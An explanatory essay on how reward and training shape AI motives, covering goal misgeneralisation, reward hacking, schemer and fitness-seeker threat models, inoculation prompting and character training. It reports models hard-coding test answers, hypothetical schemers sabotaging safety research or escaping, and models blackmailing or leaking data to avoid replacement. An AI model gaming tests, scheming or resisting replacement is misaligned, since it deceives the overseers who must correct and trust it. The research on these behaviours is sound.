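Saying that an AI system has a motive or goal can mean that the goal predicts its choices, including in situations that training didn't cover. It doesn't have to imply that the system has feelings. New situations matter most because motives that look identical in training can lead to different choices there.

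### The agent that learned to go right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded.

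This isn't reward hacking, because the score had no flaw. Every time the agent earned its 10 points, it really had reached the coin.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so something other than the reward must have produced this preference. A third agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, treating keys as a goal in themselves even though the spare keys were useless.

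More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. But an agent can keep following a simpler goal despite some training examples that contradict it. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's range of positions was quite large. Designers also have to know what to vary, which is much harder for a general assistant whose training contains thousands of accidental regularities than for a game with one coin.

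### Intelligence, habits or drives?

Silver, Singh and two DeepMind colleagues (2021) make perhaps the boldest claim for what a criterion can do. In *Reward is enough*, they hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually need to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company. They therefore suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities if the environment is rich enough.

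This hypothesis is about abilities, so even if it is right, it doesn't settle whether the pebble collector would care about pebbles, reward, or something correlated with both. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. The digital organisms never evolved the hardest logic function without rewards for simpler ones, which suggests that the amount could be impossibly large.

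Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation can explain knowledge, language or imitation, and traces the idea to behaviourism and to economists' picture of people as self-interested calculators. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to putting everything into a single number. One number can represent a weighted combination of aims, as Silver and colleagues think, but it doesn't preserve the score for each aim. With equal weights, an answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety ties with one that scores 5 for each.

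The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than determining what the system wants. Suppose a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. While it works, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens something like "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". Training doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward if they played no part in the decision. Selecting for reward also selects equally hard for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red objects if the goal is the only red object around.

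Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably end up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward. But the proofs assume that the agent explores everything thoroughly, and Turner points out that real agents can't. Many people avoid drug addiction because they foresee it and never try the drug. Similarly, a robot that cared about clean floors might avoid pressing its own reward button because doing so would make it care less about floors.

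Turner has since withdrawn part of this argument. Language models learn what reward is from their pretraining text, so they can have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen those thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that wants reward for its own sake. Models that cheat on tests don't refute this prediction, because a model can hard-code the expected answers without caring about the reward signal.

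*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, and then measured whose preferences the models followed. Versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training often followed the grader's, and did so increasingly as the run went on. In an open model, training to reward hack raised the average shift towards the grader from 33% to 86%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more responsive to the grader, but it doesn't establish that they value reward for itself. A model might follow the grader because it treats the grader's view as the best guide to what the task requires.

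Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share Turner's view that selection needn't pass on its own target, but they find this alarming. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, published online to accompany their 2025 book, they argue that solving hard problems takes persistence, so training AI to solve them will produce persistent systems. Persistence is useful even when a system pursues a slightly wrong goal. Evolution gave humans a separate desire for hot meals, rather than a single desire for descendants from which they could work out that hot meals would help. This worked well until people became clever enough to satisfy such desires without furthering reproduction.

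The argument makes a mismatch between the selection criterion and a system's goals plausible, but gives little indication of how large it would be. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and developers can add more.

### A coding agent with several ways to score well

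The behavioural selection model, mentioned earlier, offers a way to compare motives. Alex Mallen, who developed it with Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, illustrates it with a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. To see what this favours, suppose a task has ten tests, one of which wrongly demands an incorrect output. The reward model gives up to ten points but overrates confident explanations. A competent agent might then score as follows:

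| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write correct code and describe it honestly | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| To get as much reward as possible | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| To gain power after its release | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| To pass every test and to sound confident | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The motive that the developers intended scores lowest, because it loses points wherever the reward is flawed. Three very different motives tie for the highest score.

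Mallen calls agents fitness-seekers if they pursue selection itself or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Redwood Research considers such motives plausible because they are simple and need no extra reasoning about why a high score is useful. Different fitness-seeking motives can lead to different behaviour. If developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful act, an agent that wants only reward should accept, even if it knows that they will then retrain it, while an agent that wants lasting influence should refuse so that it isn't retrained.

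An agent that wants power after its release is a schemer. Its final goal might be anything that being selected would help it achieve, such as making as many paperclips as possible over the next century. It scores well in training because that is how it gets released. Mallen regards scheming as the most dangerous possibility, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. But schemers may not always get the top score. They might risk a lower score to escape or sabotage safety research, or they might mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught.

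The agent in the last row has a patchwork of narrower motives, each of which pays off in part of its training. What it would do elsewhere depends on which motives it has, since some combinations would be harmless and others could be dangerous. Such an agent does badly on unfamiliar tasks, so varied training should favour more general motives. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each kind might be enough.

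In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are more likely than classic schemers and easier to defend against. They are easier to defend against partly because each copy of a fitness-seeker wants reward for its own current actions, so the copies generally don't share a goal. He still thinks vastly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk of people losing control.

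Developers can make the intended motive more competitive by correcting faulty tests or by checking for bad behaviour before release. Such checks are effective against an agent that openly chases reward, but less so against a schemer, which has a strong incentive to pass them. If developers can't detect schemers, the checks could even favour them.

### How much depends on the starting point?

A motive can have the highest score and still lose, if it starts with little influence or training stops early. Treat two motives like the competing types in replicator dynamics, so that their relative influence changes each round in proportion to their scores. Say the intended motive starts with 99 times as much influence as a rival but scores 1% less. After $n$ rounds, the ratio is

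$$99 \times 0.99^n$$

After 100 rounds, the intended motive still has 36 times as much influence as the rival. The rival catches up after about 460 rounds and has more influence from then on. So the criterion matters more relative to the starting point when training is longer and the flaws in the score are larger.

Training may not find the behaviour that scores highest. A model gets no reward for a hack it never tries, however well the hack would have scored. If training penalises a crude version of the hack early on, the model may never try the subtle version that would have succeeded. Mallen expects that many current models finish training without learning some hacks that the reward would favour, and that even dangerously capable systems will not have the highest-scoring behaviour possible.

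Several readers of Mallen's essay thought these starting biases deserved more attention than the scores. One argued that the first dangerous systems will probably be far from the best possible score, so the biases may influence their motives more than the scores do. Mallen said he would welcome more research on this. Another reader objected to the argument that scheming is likely because a huge number of long-term goals would lead to it. This reader argued that counting goals is uninformative unless one knows how readily a neural network learns each of them. For example, there are vastly more nonsensical ways to continue a sentence than sensible ones, yet trained models rarely produce nonsense.

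A third reader pointed out that the model omits reflection, which could become a main influence on the motives of capable systems. An agent that examines its own conflicting drives might decide to follow some and suppress others, and the ones it follows need not be those that scored best in training. Mallen acknowledges that long reasoning could produce preferences quite unlike those that training selected, but discussion of this is still speculative.

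The objection with the most evidence behind it is that developers train models on written principles as well as rewards. Anthropic trains models on documents about their intended character, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification. The reader who raised this objection considered such training the most promising approach available and thought it fitted poorly into Mallen's framework. Mallen replied that much of this training also uses reinforcement learning, and that his model can represent the rest as further causes of selection. Both points are true, but knowing which behaviour scores highest doesn't tell us what a model will learn from an explanation.

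### Same behaviour, different instructions

Two papers from October 2025 found that changing the instructions while rewarding the same behaviour can make a great difference to what a system learns. This suggests that the criterion alone does not decide what the system learns.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. The researchers repeated the training with one instruction added: "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction after training, the new model answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

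Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose the model would write a Spanish word with probability $p = 0.01$ when nobody mentions Spanish, and $p = 0.9$ when told to speak it. With the instruction, the loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.1, and the push towards Spanish, which is proportional to $1-p$, falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The model can fit the training examples by following the instruction, and its general habits change much less.

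The meaning of the instruction matters. Training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, or that it habitually wrote subtly faulty code, greatly reduced this effect. A similar instruction that didn't mention the faults didn't reduce it. In another test, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after Tan and colleagues had taught the model that fact.

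Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to models that game tests. They trained a small model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without those instructions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, probably because it had still learned to write valid code and follow directions.

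The method also reduced flattery, toxicity and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But its effect depends on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave more protection afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases.

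Both papers trained models to copy examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) instead tried the method in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts. Two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt, but almost never did so once the researchers removed the instruction. This fits the results from Anthropic's production environments, where telling models that cheating was acceptable limited the spread of bad behaviour.

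The bad behaviour may still appear in response to certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could become malicious when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. When they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, it gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Having the model reason, or training it on its own outputs as reinforcement learning does, generally reduced the problem in inoculated models but didn't remove it.

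### Teaching a model why

Developers can also try to settle the ambiguity by telling the model what the examples are meant to teach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different documents before training both to express the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. They settled the ambiguity, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but without new examples of the behaviour.

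Li and colleagues also tested whether models would do harm to avoid being replaced, for example by leaking company data. Training on documents that explained the intended principles, then on examples of good conduct in ordinary chats, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but no documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With many more examples, this second method matched the first in the second model, so documents may matter less when developers have plenty of good examples.

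They then compared a bare list of rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions helped. One model reinterpreted a rule to excuse harm in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% with the sub-rules, and 2% with the explanations.

Anthropic found something similar in its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to act unethically, in scenarios much like those in the test. This lowered its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset a tenth of the size did equally well, although in its examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

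Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

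One explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) discusses this idea, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses it to explain why values carry over better than rules. A value such as "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a whole character, whereas a rule such as "whenever X happens, I do Y" applies only to X. If so, the pretrained model would largely determine which motives training could select, rather than just biasing it towards some of them.

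Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. In their experiment, the reinforcement learning that followed training on the documents also rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog found new failures in leading models, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

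Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested that case in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They gave an open model, gpt-oss-20b, character training, which taught it a set of principles through documents, examples and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking them. In one experiment, the reward was for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, the model without character training gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, up from 8%, while the models with character training did so 60% of the time. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. Continuing to reward models for following the principles on other prompts only slowed the change, and the rate still reached 65%. Character training didn't stop models from learning to cheat on coding tasks either.

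Models did about equally badly here whether their principles came with no reason, with the reason that the constitution required them, or with an argument that following them served American interests. That last argument is an odd reason not to help people make weapons, so a better one might have worked for longer. But Li and colleagues tested models in new situations where nothing had rewarded bad behaviour, and explanations may well help much more there than against a reward for breaking the rules.

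Character training still had some effect. The models cheated less than the original model on written tasks that were unlike the coding problems where cheating had been rewarded. They also still took some account of the rules they broke. Before 92% of their harmful answers to disguised requests, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this only 34% of the time and often gave no justification.
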